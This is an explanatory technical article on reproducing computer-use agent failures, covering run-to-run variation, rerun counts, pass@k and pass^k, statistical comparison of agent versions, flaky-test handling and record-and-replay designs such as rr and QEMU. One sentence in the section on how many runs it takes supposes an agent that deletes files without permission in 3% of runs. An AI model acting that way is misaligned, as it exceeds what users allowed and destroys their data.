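# Reproducing and Diagnosing Computer-Use Agent Failures with Deterministic Replay

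## Why a failed run seldom repeats

A computer-use agent is a program in which an AI model reads a computer's screen and issues clicks, keystrokes or commands to carry out a task. People use these agents to search websites, fill in forms, manage files and move work between applications. The agents still fail often, and their failures are hard to debug because the same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. When a developer starts a failed task again from the beginning (a rerun), it may succeed.

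Programmers had this problem long before AI agents existed. One of their main solutions was deterministic replay, which records whatever reaches a program from outside and then runs the program again on those inputs. Computer-use agents are harder to replay than most programs because they react to a whole desktop or website, and because the model often runs on someone else's servers.

### The agent loop

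A run is a loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for using its Claude models in this way, describes these steps:

1. The surrounding software sends the model the user's instruction and a list of the actions it may request. Anthropic's current list has 17, among them taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, scrolling and waiting.
2. The model replies with one or more actions, for example a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down.
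3. The software carries out the actions in order, in a virtual machine or container, and stops at the first one that fails.
4. It sends back the results, normally with a new screenshot, and the model replies again on the basis of everything so far.
5. The loop ends when the model requests no further action or when the software reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The model operates the computer through a harness, the software that sets up the task, takes the screenshots, executes the actions and records the run. Even routine steps in the harness can go wrong. For example, if it shrinks screenshots before sending them to the model, it has to scale the model's coordinates back up, or the clicks land in the wrong place.

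In a benchmark, the harness also calls a grader, the code or model that determines whether the final state counts as success. OSWorld, the desktop benchmark used for many of the measurements below, is typical. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes each OSWorld task as an instruction, a snapshot (a saved copy of a virtual machine, including its files and windows) and a script that inspects the machine at the end and returns a score. A run's trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, model outputs and actions.

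### How often the outcome changes

*GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu et al., 2026) ran six models three times each on the 361 tasks of OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. Each model's three runs of a task used the same harness and decoding settings and started from a clean snapshot. Depending on the model, between 11.8% and 20.4% of tasks produced both a zero and a positive score across the three runs. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest rate. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had much better average scores, but still produced both outcomes on 12.4% and 12.7% of tasks.

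Running each task three times undercounts the tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. An agent that solves a task nine times in ten will show both a success and a failure in three runs only about 27% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 ten times per task on OSWorld. It solved about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so roughly 42% of tasks had both outcomes.

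Benchmark totals hide most of the variation between runs. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran four models twice on the same 278 tasks, and total pass rates changed by at most 1.4 percentage points between runs, but the set of tasks passed changed more. For GPT-5.4 mini using browser tools, the overlap between the two sets was 0.90, so about 25 tasks passed in only one of the two runs. Scores on a single task can also vary widely where graders give partial credit. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

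### Four places where two runs can part

Two runs of the same task can differ in the model's output, the timing of actions relative to the interface, the state of the environment, or the harness and grader.

The most obvious source of variation is the model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of one), and the serving software usually draws from those probabilities at random. At a setting called temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, but results can still vary on ordinary servers. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times per configuration on 500 software-repair tasks, and one agent's score at temperature 0 ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%. They attribute this to floating-point rounding, parallel computation and the way servers batch requests.

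Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined temperature 0 with batch-invariant inference, in which a model's output for one request does not depend on the other requests the server processes with it. One of their three models, OpenCUA, still solved 25.9% of tasks in an average run but only 18.0% in all three runs. These numbers would have been equal if the runs had repeated exactly. Since the decoding was fixed, the remaining variation presumably came from the model's inputs.

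Timing is one reason a failed run seldom repeats. A click that is right for the screenshot may be wrong by the time the application receives it, and the delay depends on how long the model takes to answer. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) describe an agent that picks the correct position for clicking a moving balloon but misses by 84 pixels. They also tested an agent under two conditions, with the same screens changing on the same schedule. It succeeded 96% of the time when the chance to respond stayed open until it acted, but only 29% of the time when the task kept moving. Chen and Wang designed their tasks to change quickly, so most office work should suffer less, but a page that is still loading or a dialog that opens late can cause the same problem.

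The environment differs between runs even when nobody has changed it. Yang and colleagues reset a machine to the same clean snapshot twice, one minute apart, and the first frames already differed. The desktop clock is enough to cause this. Yang and colleagues also list notifications, cursor animation, live web content and small differences in how the system draws text and windows. Later in a run, keyboard focus, a leftover selection or an unrelated dialog can change what the same click does.

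Purely cosmetic changes to the desktop sometimes affect whether a model completes a task. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made such changes between runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

Harness and grader errors are easy to overlook because they look like agent errors. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 trajectories that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong (17.5% for OSWorld). In most of these cases, the grader had rejected a valid solution. In the rest, the task itself was broken. For example, one OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

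An overly narrow grader can make results differ between runs, whereas a broken task fails every time. If the grader accepts one valid route and rejects another, an agent that varies its route will pass some runs and fail others, even though its work is always acceptable. There is decent evidence that something like this happens. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to spell out what the grader checks for, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some graders also use a model's judgments. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor with much longer tasks, these account for 11.53% of the total score.

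### How small differences add up

Each new screenshot goes into the next model call, so a difference at one step becomes part of the input to every later step. Yang and colleagues show two runs that share their first four steps, diverge at the fifth, and end with opposite scores.

If an agent repeats each step exactly with probability p, independently of the other steps, it repeats a run of n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that repeats each step 98% of the time would therefore repeat a 30-step run, about the length of a task in the original OSWorld, only about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

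Longer tasks are much less likely to repeat exactly. *OSWorld 2.0* reports an average of 318 tool calls per task for Claude Opus 4.7. If each call has a 0.98 probability of repeating, the chance of an identical run is about one in 600. Raising that chance back to 55% would require a per-call probability of about 0.998.

A constant p is a crude assumption, and 0.98 looks high given measurements on other kinds of agent, which suggest that runs tend to diverge early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that call software tools and found that 60% of first divergences occurred within the first two steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared the action sequences of repeated runs. Agreement for a Llama model was 0.38 at the first step, 0.27 at the second and 0.13 at the third, while agreement for Claude was still 0.74 after two steps.

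Two runs can still take different routes to the same outcome. In Yang and colleagues' data, between 79.6% and 88.2% of tasks, depending on the model, had the same outcome in all three runs, even though the screens were probably never identical. The arithmetic concerns only whether a run will repeat step for step, so it can't be used to estimate how often the outcome will change.

### What it means to reproduce a failure

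People use "reproducing a failure" for at least three different things, and a tool that delivers one of them may not deliver the others.

The weakest form of replay shows the same record again. A viewer steps through the stored screenshots, outputs and actions without executing anything. This works whenever the recording is complete, and it is often enough to find out what the agent clicked. It cannot show what would have happened if the agent had clicked something else. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) writes in *NovaFabric*, a report on an open-source recorder for agent runs, that because model providers change their systems, running the agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

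In a stronger sense, reproducing a run means executing the same steps and arriving at the same state. Two older techniques aim at this. One, record-and-replay, logs a program's nondeterministic inputs as it runs, such as the bytes it reads from a network, and later re-executes the program using the logged inputs. The log can leave out nearly everything else because most of what a process does depends entirely on its current state, as Quinn and Alvaro explain in *Deterministic Record-and-Replay*.

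Deterministic simulation testing runs a system in a simulation where one seed determines the clock, scheduling, network and faults. A seed is the number that fixes the whole output of a pseudo-random number generator. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes how the database's developers simulate an entire cluster of machines in a single-threaded process, so they can repeat any simulated run perfectly.

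Neither technique works unchanged for an agent. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a hosted model's seed is useful configuration information but does not guarantee an exact repeat. A recording of the environment's replies also has no reply for a request the agent did not make in the original run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore treats the model call as the one remaining nondeterministic input in a replay, even though a local model handling a single stream of requests with a fixed seed did repeat exactly. The method records the model's output and reports how often the replayed actions match the originals, rather than asserting that they do. A replay agreement rate is the measured share that match under a stated comparison.

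The stated comparison matters a great deal. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code that operates simulated applications, and executed the recorded code again unchanged. No model was involved. They did this once with the benchmark's declared settings, and once while also resetting the random-number generator before every interaction. The number of failures that "replayed" was:

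| What had to match the original | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One run hit a resource limit, so the lower two rows could reach at most 70. Of the 29 runs that missed the strictest standard under the declared settings, 25 first differed only in printed text about when a login token expires. The other four ended with the same verdict but different rows in the database, so anyone who checked only the verdict would have missed them. A claim that a failure replays is therefore incomplete without a list of what was compared. So is a claim of "exact replay", which means only that the runs matched at every point compared.

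In the remaining, statistical sense, reproducing a failure means obtaining the same failure rate. Software engineers call a test flaky when it passes in some runs and fails in others although nothing under test has changed. By that definition, every benchmark task on which Yang and colleagues recorded both zero and positive scores was flaky.

A single rerun is weak evidence about a task that fails only some of the time. *PreAct* (2026), which stores programs for repeated computer tasks and reruns them, lists several programs that ran to the end and still scored zero. One of these failures recurred in five out of five repetitions, another in four and a third in two. Reproducing the third means finding that the task again fails in about 40% of runs, whether or not those runs take the same steps. A developer who changes the agent and sees this task pass once has learned almost nothing, since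 the unchanged agent would have passed about 60% of the time.

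## Deciding whether a failure is constant, intermittent or the harness's fault

Before investigating a failed run, a developer should find out how often the task fails. If it fails every time, rerunning it will reproduce the failure. If it fails one time in ten, most reruns will show nothing wrong, and the recording of the original run may be the best evidence. If the harness or the grader caused the failure, time spent studying the agent's decisions is mostly wasted.

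### Sorting failures by rerunning

A workable procedure is:

1. Look at how the run ended. If the model's server returned an error, the virtual machine stopped responding or the grader crashed, the run is not evidence about the agent. Fix the problem and run the task again.
2. Compare the final state with the instruction. If the work is acceptable and the grader rejected it, the fault lies with the grader. Dong and colleagues judged about 15% of the failure verdicts in their audit wrong, so this check is worth a few minutes.
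3. Rerun the task, say ten times, from the same snapshot and with the same model, settings and harness. Keep a full recording of every run.
4. Count the failures, leaving out the run that started the investigation. The developer picked the task because that run failed, so including it would make the failure look more frequent than it is.

The harness checks come first because a harness fault can also be constant or intermittent, so counting failures will not expose it.

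A constant failure is the easiest to work with, since any run will show it and a few runs are enough to test a change. For an intermittent failure, the developer needs to estimate how often it occurs and record both passing and failing runs to compare. After repairing a harness fault, the developer should rerun every task the fault could have affected, including the ones that passed.

Constant failures can be much rarer than intermittent ones. In *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding assistants, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one agent five times on each of 32 cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. They chose a mid-range model because its results would vary a lot, so a stronger or weaker model would probably have fewer mixed cases.

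A few runs can't establish that a failure is constant. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 in all three runs of the expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*. *SaaS-Bench* interprets this as a sign of a deterministic failure. That may be right, but an agent that scored higher in 60% of its runs would still fail to do so three times in a row about 6% of the time. Equal scores can also come from different mistakes, so it helps to check whether the same checkpoints failed in each run.

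Claude Sonnet 4.6 had clearly intermittent results on another task in the benchmark, a personnel grievance that involved several business applications, with scores of 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679. The developers rule out the environment as a cause because they restored the same initial state before each run. This seems too strong, because a reset does not control how fast pages load or how the model's servers behave. The agent passed no checks in the worst run, and a crashed browser session could produce the same score, so someone should look at how that run ended before blaming the model.

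### How many runs it takes to see a failure

Suppose a task fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 30%, this is 2.996 / 0.357 = 8.4, which rounds up to nine runs.

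| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that ten runs show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 9 | 3% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 3% | 99 | 74% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |

Ten runs are therefore enough to catch most failures that would annoy a user daily, but not rare, serious ones. If an agent deletes files without permission in 3% of runs, ten runs would miss the problem about three times in four, but a company running the task a thousand times a day would see about 30 incidents.

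Conventional software tests usually fail much less often than agents do, so finding the flaky ones takes many more runs. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025) ran the test suite of a quantum-computing library 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. The median failure rate of the flaky tests was 9 in 10,000, for which the formula gives more than 3,300 runs. They also cite earlier work in which 10, 100 and 1,000 reruns exposed only about 26%, 45% and 67% of flaky tests.

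One rerun is usually enough to check whether a software test failed because of flakiness, but it is not enough to tell whether an agent's failure is constant. Flaky tests rarely fail. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) estimates that it takes about 170 reruns to be 95% confident that a passing test is not flaky. A flaky test that has just failed will therefore nearly always pass the second time, so a second failure points to a real fault. An agent that fails a task 60% of the time will also fail the rerun 60% of the time, so a second failure is weak evidence that the problem is constant.

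The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays the same from run to run, so it can be badly wrong when conditions change. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, took 137 tests that other researchers had confirmed as flaky and ran them on different hardware. Fewer than half showed any flakiness, and most of the others gave the same result in all 100 runs. If an agent failed on a busy server, a hundred clean runs on an idle workstation may be very weak evidence about that failure.

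Changing the conditions can sometimes make a rare failure common enough to study. Shaker, the tool that Leal and colleagues evaluated, puts heavy load on the processor and memory while a test runs. One timer test passed 100 times out of 100 on an unloaded machine and failed 6 times out of 100 under load. Over the whole set, though, Shaker exposed 51 flaky tests and plain rerunning exposed 49. Most of the reproduced flakiness came from network behavior and randomness, which extra load does not affect. For an agent, adding load is worth trying when a slow page or late dialog is the suspected cause, but probably not otherwise.

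### Showing that a fix worked

The same arithmetic applies after a repair. If a task used to fail 10% of the time, the unchanged agent would still pass ten runs in a row 35% of the time. It would pass 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so 29 clean runs are reasonable evidence that something has improved.

Clean runs put an upper limit on the failure rate, but they do not show that the failure has gone. After n clean runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n for all but small n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Thirty clean runs put the failure rate below about 10%, and a hundred put it below about 3%. Showing that an unsafe action now happens in fewer than one run in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs.

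Developers seldom know the original failure rate well, which makes these checks weaker than they look. Three failures in ten runs give an estimated rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. A developer who relies on the 30% estimate will plan nine runs to test the fix. If the true rate is 7%, the unrepaired agent would pass all nine about half the time. It is safer to measure the failure rate carefully before changing anything, and to plan the check around the low end of the interval.

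A constant failure is much easier to handle. If the task failed ten times out of ten before the change, even two or three passes afterwards are strong evidence that the change mattered, provided nothing else changed.

### Measuring success over several runs

Two measures, pass@k and pass^k, summarize repeated runs over a whole benchmark. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has run a task m times and succeeded c times, the estimates for that task are

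pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

For example, a task that succeeds in seven of ten runs has an ordinary success rate, or pass@1, of 70%. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. Only one consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 99%. In 35 of them, all three runs are successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%.

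The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the chance that k runs of a task include both a success and a failure, so it is useful for separating constant failures from intermittent ones across a benchmark. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest has only constant failures, while an agent that solves every task half the time has only intermittent ones. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first agent's pass@3 and pass^3 are also 50%, but the second's are 87.5% and 12.5%.

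Real agents have many constant failures and many intermittent ones. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran web agents three times each on 187 shopping tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. A plain agent using Gemini 3 Flash solved 54% of tasks at least once and 42% every time. With GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 47% and 28%. GPT-5.4 mini, the weaker model, therefore had more tasks that it never solved and more that it solved only sometimes.

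Extra attempts also raise agents' scores on long tasks with partial credit. In *SaaS-Bench*, taking the best of three runs rather than one raised the average checkpoint score of four models by about 8 percentage points. A user who gets only one attempt would not see that gain.

### Comparing two versions of an agent

Random variation affects benchmark totals as well as single tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this in six coding agents, pairing each of three models with each of two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and manages the conversation). They ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature its developers recommend, for 60,000 trajectories in all.

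An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and temperature. The standard deviation across runs was typically about 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation, which rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points for one agent. It did delay the first difference between runs. For one agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from the 5th to the 56th, which is still very early in a long trajectory.

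An improvement of two points from one run of each version is therefore close to meaningless. Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs that each version needs:

n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the improvement one wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation across runs. The usual choices are z₁ = 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With σ at 1.5 points, it takes nine runs of each version to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

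Smaller benchmarks need more runs for the same precision. If individual tasks vary equally, scores on a 100-task benchmark have about 2.2 times the standard deviation of scores on a 500-task benchmark, so the smaller one needs about five times as many runs. Most computer-use benchmarks have fewer than 500 tasks.

When there is only one run of each version, McNemar's test makes good use of the fact that both attempted the same tasks. Suppose an old and a new version each attempt 100 tasks once:

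| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 50 | 6 |
| **Old version fails** | 14 | 30 |

The score rose from 56 to 64. The two versions agree on 80 tasks and differ on 20, and McNemar's test uses only those 20. If the versions were equally good, each of the 20 would be as likely to favor one as the other, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed 14 to 6 would be 0.115. The eight-point gain is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level. A split of 15 to 5 would be significant (p = 0.041).

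For larger samples, an approximate version of the test compares (b − c)² / (b + c) with 3.84, where b and c are the two counts of disagreements. In the example this is 64/20 = 3.2, which is also below the threshold. Leal and colleagues used the exact test to compare Shaker's 51 detections with the 49 from plain rerunning, and got p = 0.84.

The test covers the benchmark as a whole, so it does not show which of the 14 newly passing tasks the new version has fixed. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5.4 mini's results differed between runs on about 25 of 278 tasks even though nothing had changed. To make a claim about one task, a developer has to run that task repeatedly.

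### Retries, quarantine and hidden faults

Software companies have long dealt with flaky tests, mainly by rerunning them. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reports that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of its tests had some flakiness. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Tests that operate a user interface tend to be flakier. In another count, which evidently used a narrower definition, Google found that 1.65% of all its tests were flaky, compared with 10% to 19% of tests that drove a browser through WebDriver, a common automation tool.

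Google let developers mark a test as flaky, and then reported a failure only if the test failed three times in a row. Another tool quarantined the flakiest tests so that they no longer blocked releases, and filed a bug for developers to repair them.

Both practices can hide real faults. Micco acknowledges that quarantine could easily mask a real bug in the product, and told a reader who asked how often this happened that Google kept no accurate count. Retries can also hide faults. If a code change makes a test fail 30% of the time, the test will fail three times in a row in only 2.7% of cases (0.3³), so the retry rule would let the change through about 97% of the time.

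There is good evidence that flaky tests catch real faults. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, studied 10,000 builds of the Chromium browser. Chromium's test system reruns a failed test up to five times and blocks the build only if every rerun fails. In 1,766 (73%) of the 2,415 builds where this happened, every test that failed consistently had been flaky in some other build. Ignoring tests with a history of flakiness would have missed the problem in all 1,766.

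The study probably understates the harm of retrying, because it counts a failure as a real fault only if it persists through every rerun. It therefore misclassifies real but intermittent faults as flakiness.

Intermittent failures matter more for agents than for ordinary tests, because an agent's variation is frequently the behavior the developer needs to know about, while flakiness in an ordinary test often has little to do with the product. A harness that retries each failed task twice and reports the final result as pass@1 is really reporting pass@3. A task that the agent solves 40% of the time would appear to succeed 78% of the time.

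Quarantine is easier to defend, as long as the task keeps running. A team can stop a flaky task from blocking releases while still tracking its failure rate, and investigate if the rate changes. Teams often return to such tests. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (Hashemi, Tahir and Rasheed, 2022) examined 452 code changes that dealt with flaky tests and found that developers had repaired the test, rather than skipping or removing it, in more than 80% of cases. However, that sample would not include flaky tests that everyone ignored.

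### Logging infrastructure errors separately

Automatic retries are appropriate when the infrastructure failed and the agent never had a fair attempt. To apply them safely, the harness has to record why each run ended, separately from the grader's verdict. A useful set of reasons would include:

- the agent declared the task finished
- the run reached its step limit or time limit
- the model provider returned an error or cut off a reply
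- the harness could not parse or execute an action
- the virtual machine, browser or network failed
- the grader itself crashed

The harness should store the original error message and keep every retried attempt instead of overwriting it. If the grader crashes, the harness should record the result as "invalid", not zero, because a zero looks the same as an agent failure once it enters an average.

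Podivilov and colleagues give two examples of what such records can reveal. In one, their coding agent's quality dropped in a weekly test for no obvious reason. The final answers gave little sign of the cause, but the log showed that a run had ended in a crash, which they traced to a timing bug in how the harness ran several tools at once.

Their other example is harder to classify. Kimi K2.6 came last on their leaderboard, and 20 of 21 reviews of its tool use reported badly formed tool requests. Podivilov and colleagues attribute these to a parsing bug at the company serving the model. But in 15 of the 21 reviews, the agent kept sending nearly the same request after error messages had listed the missing fields. The provider may have caused the first error, but the agent still recovered badly, so a failure log needs room for more than one cause.

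Timeouts are also ambiguous, because a run can time out when the agent takes unnecessary steps or when the model's server is slow. Recording how long each model call, action and screenshot took usually shows which happened.

Hajimiri and colleagues reran a task immediately whenever they found that a network failure or browser crash had caused it to fail. For agents that carry memories from one task to the next, the rerun has to happen before the next task starts, because a spoiled run also affects what the agent remembers later.

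Rerunning in this way can inflate scores if people look for infrastructure problems only in the runs that failed, because they will discard some unlucky failures but no lucky successes. Teams can avoid this by writing down, before the evaluation starts, which errors make a run invalid, and applying that rule to every run whatever its score. They should also publish the number of invalid runs for each agent. A much higher count for one agent suggests that it is causing some of the errors itself, for example by opening so many tabs that the browser crashes.

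## Choosing what to record and at which layer

An intermittent failure may not recur for dozens of runs, so the harness has to be recording when it happens. The saved data limits what a developer can reproduce later, and the developer has to choose what to save before knowing what will go wrong.

### The boundary principle

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains record-and-replay using a boundary around part of the system. The recorder saves every input that crosses into the boundary and any nondeterminism inside it. On replay, only the part inside the boundary runs again.

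Suppose a script reads the clock, asks a model a question and edits a file according to the answer. The recorder needs to save the time, the answer and the original file, but not the thousands of instructions in between, because the processor will repeat those by itself.

In *To Catch a Failure*, O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues describe record-and-replay as "all or nothing", because a replay missing even one input will probably end up in a very different state.

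During replay, the parts of the system inside the recording boundary run again, and saved replies replace everything outside it. A wider boundary lets a developer examine more of the system, but it adds recording overhead because more interactions cross it.

### How rr records a program

Mozilla's developers built rr, a debugger for Linux, to catch intermittent test failures in the Firefox browser. Its boundary lies between a group of processes and the operating system's kernel. It works as follows:

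1. Programs use system calls to ask the kernel for anything outside their own memory, such as data from a file or network. When recording, rr pauses the program at each call and saves whatever the kernel wrote to its registers and memory. When replaying, it skips the call and writes in the saved result, without opening the file or contacting the network.
2. The kernel can also interrupt a program with a signal. rr saves the state that the kernel sets up for the program's signal handler, and on replay it writes that state straight into memory.
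3. Threads on different cores can race to change the same memory. rr avoids this by running one thread at a time on a single core and recording when it switches between them.
4. Signals and thread switches have to arrive at exactly the same point on replay. rr finds that point using a hardware counter of conditional branches, together with the contents of the registers. It can't use the processor's instruction counters because they are slightly inaccurate. For example, they count an instruction twice if it causes a page fault and restarts.
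5. A few instructions give different results each time, such as the one that reads the processor's time counter. rr intercepts these or stops programs from using them.

Recording with rr took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as running normally on four of five test workloads. One of the four, a set of Firefox tests, produced less than 1 MB of compressed log per second. The fifth workload, a parallel software build, took almost eight times as long, partly because rr forced it onto one core.

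Developers can also use rr to simulate running a program backwards. During a replay, rr takes frequent checkpoints, each typically in under ten milliseconds. To go back, it restores an earlier checkpoint and runs forward to the point the developer wants. A developer who finds a wrong value in memory can use this to find the instruction that wrote it. Developers can't do anything similar with a hosted model, because they can't record its computation.

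Recording helps only if the failure occurs while the recorder is running, and running on one core makes some failures rarer. The Firefox developers sometimes ran a test 100,000 times without seeing the failure they wanted. They then added "chaos mode", in which rr makes random scheduling decisions to provoke unusual thread orders. They found that on desktop Linux it could often reproduce a bug that had appeared only on Android. Chaos mode slows programs down a lot, so it is optional.

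### Five places to draw the boundary for an agent

| Layer | What runs again in a replay | Failures it can bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tool calls | The harness code | Parsing errors, wrong coordinate scaling, missing context |
| Input events | A live desktop or website | Failures that the same clicks cause every time |
| Browser runtime | The browser and the page's code | Page bugs, including ones that depend on the order of events |
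| Process tree | Chosen programs and the processes they start | Crashes and races in the harness or an application |
| Whole virtual machine | The operating system and all its applications | Failures that involve several applications or the system itself |

### Model and tool calls

Most agent recorders work at this layer. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a typical design, in which a proxy forwards each request to the model provider and saves the request and response in a "cassette" file. During replay, the proxy looks up each request in the file and returns the saved response, so the replay takes milliseconds and costs nothing.

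Recording also takes little time and storage. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) reports 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 KB per recorded call, with no detectable slowdown in calls to a small local model.

These figures come from agents that handle text, and screenshots take up far more space. If the harness resends all earlier screenshots with each request, a 300-step run will send 45,150 copies of 300 images. At half a megabyte per image, storing every copy takes about 23 GB, while storing each image once takes 150 MB. The recorder should therefore save each image once, under its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents), and refer to it by that hash.

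Recorders can also change the run they record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that one part of NovaFabric used to read each streamed response to the end to measure its size. The agent received nothing until the whole response had arrived, which could easily change the timing of its next click.

This layer is useful for finding errors in what the harness sent to the model. *reeltime*, an open-source recorder for Python agents, includes an example where a model correctly finds one file in a directory listing, then answers that another, invoice.pdf, is missing. The recorded requests show that the script had cut the listing from 791 characters to 280 before the second question, so the text the model received did not include invoice.pdf.

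Any call that the recorder does not intercept runs live during the replay. For example, *reeltime* cannot intercept WebSocket connections or random numbers from generators that the program creates itself. In Chawla and Koul's system, developers mark the calls to record, and any unmarked call runs live.

Recording at this layer omits the state of the computer, which is its biggest gap for a computer-use agent. A replay returns saved screenshots and performs no clicks. It can show that the harness scaled a coordinate wrongly, but it doesn't change files or databases, so a developer who needs to restore the desktop has to start from a snapshot.

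### Input events

An input recorder saves mouse and keyboard events and replays them on a live machine. The log is tiny, but it doesn't capture the state of the desktop, which has usually changed by the time of replay. In Yang and colleagues' test, two resets to the same snapshot produced different first frames, so replayed clicks may land on different screens even after a reset.

Raw coordinates are especially fragile, since moving a window is enough to make a click miss. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) describes a tool that repeats workflows a user has demonstrated once and assumes they will run on the same machine with similar monitor and window layouts. In *EchoPath*, Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026) instead save a picture of each click's target and look for it in the current screenshot. They recorded tasks at 1920 × 1080 and replayed them at 1600 × 900, so reusing the recorded coordinates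 would not have worked.

Correcting where a click lands during replay helps repeat successful work, but it can hide the failure a developer wants to reproduce. If the agent originally missed a button because a window had moved, the corrected click will hit it and the task may succeed. For debugging, it is better to replay the original coordinates and stop if the screen differs from the recording.

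Replaying input also repeats its effects, so if the agent sent an email, the replay will send it again. Developers should replay input only on a machine they can reset, with no access to real accounts.

### Browsers, processes and virtual machines

Replay, a company that makes debugging tools, records the browser's calls to system libraries. When a replayed browser calls the function that reads a file, for example, it receives the saved data and the real function does not run. Replay estimates that library calls cover at least 99% of a program's interactions with its environment. The exceptions include memory shared with other processes and time read directly from the processor. Recording these requires adding code to the browser, so the agent has to use a modified browser.

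Runtime replay differs from the "session replay" that many website-monitoring tools offer. Replay's *Time Travel* explains that session replay redraws the page's elements, whereas runtime replay executes the page's code again. With runtime replay, a developer can check whether a button's click handler ran and what the page sent to its server. This would help diagnose a click that arrived before the page was ready, but not a failure in a spreadsheet or a file manager.

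Process-level recording covers any program that rr can run. Mozilla's *Debugging Firefox with rr* explains how to record the browser alone or the entire test harness with all its processes. It reports a slowdown of about 1.2 times on a physical machine and 1.4 times in a virtual one. The virtual machine must give programs access to the processor's counters, which most cloud providers did not allow in 2017. Many agents run in cloud machines, so teams should check whether their provider allows this before planning to use rr. rr also can't record programs that use the graphics processor directly.

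A virtual-machine recorder has the widest boundary. QEMU's *Execution Record/Replay*, part of the documentation for an open-source machine emulator, lists what goes into its log:

- clock readings
- mouse, keyboard and microphone input
- network packets
- data from serial ports
- random numbers from outside the machine
- events such as a shutdown

QEMU counts the instructions between events so that it can replay each event at the same point in execution. The agent's clicks should therefore also arrive at the same point, whether the harness sent them through an emulated mouse or over the network.

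The main drawback is that the machine runs much more slowly than usual, because QEMU's instruction-counting mode does not work with hardware virtualization. The model still answers at its normal speed, so pages take longer to load relative to the agent's clicks, which could cause failures or prevent them. Checkpoints also tend to use more resources than in rr, because they have to cover a whole operating system.

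All the heavier recorders have this problem to some degree. The failure rate is worth measuring with and without the recorder. If a task normally fails in 30% of runs but passes 20 times in a row under the recorder, the recorder has almost certainly changed the conditions.

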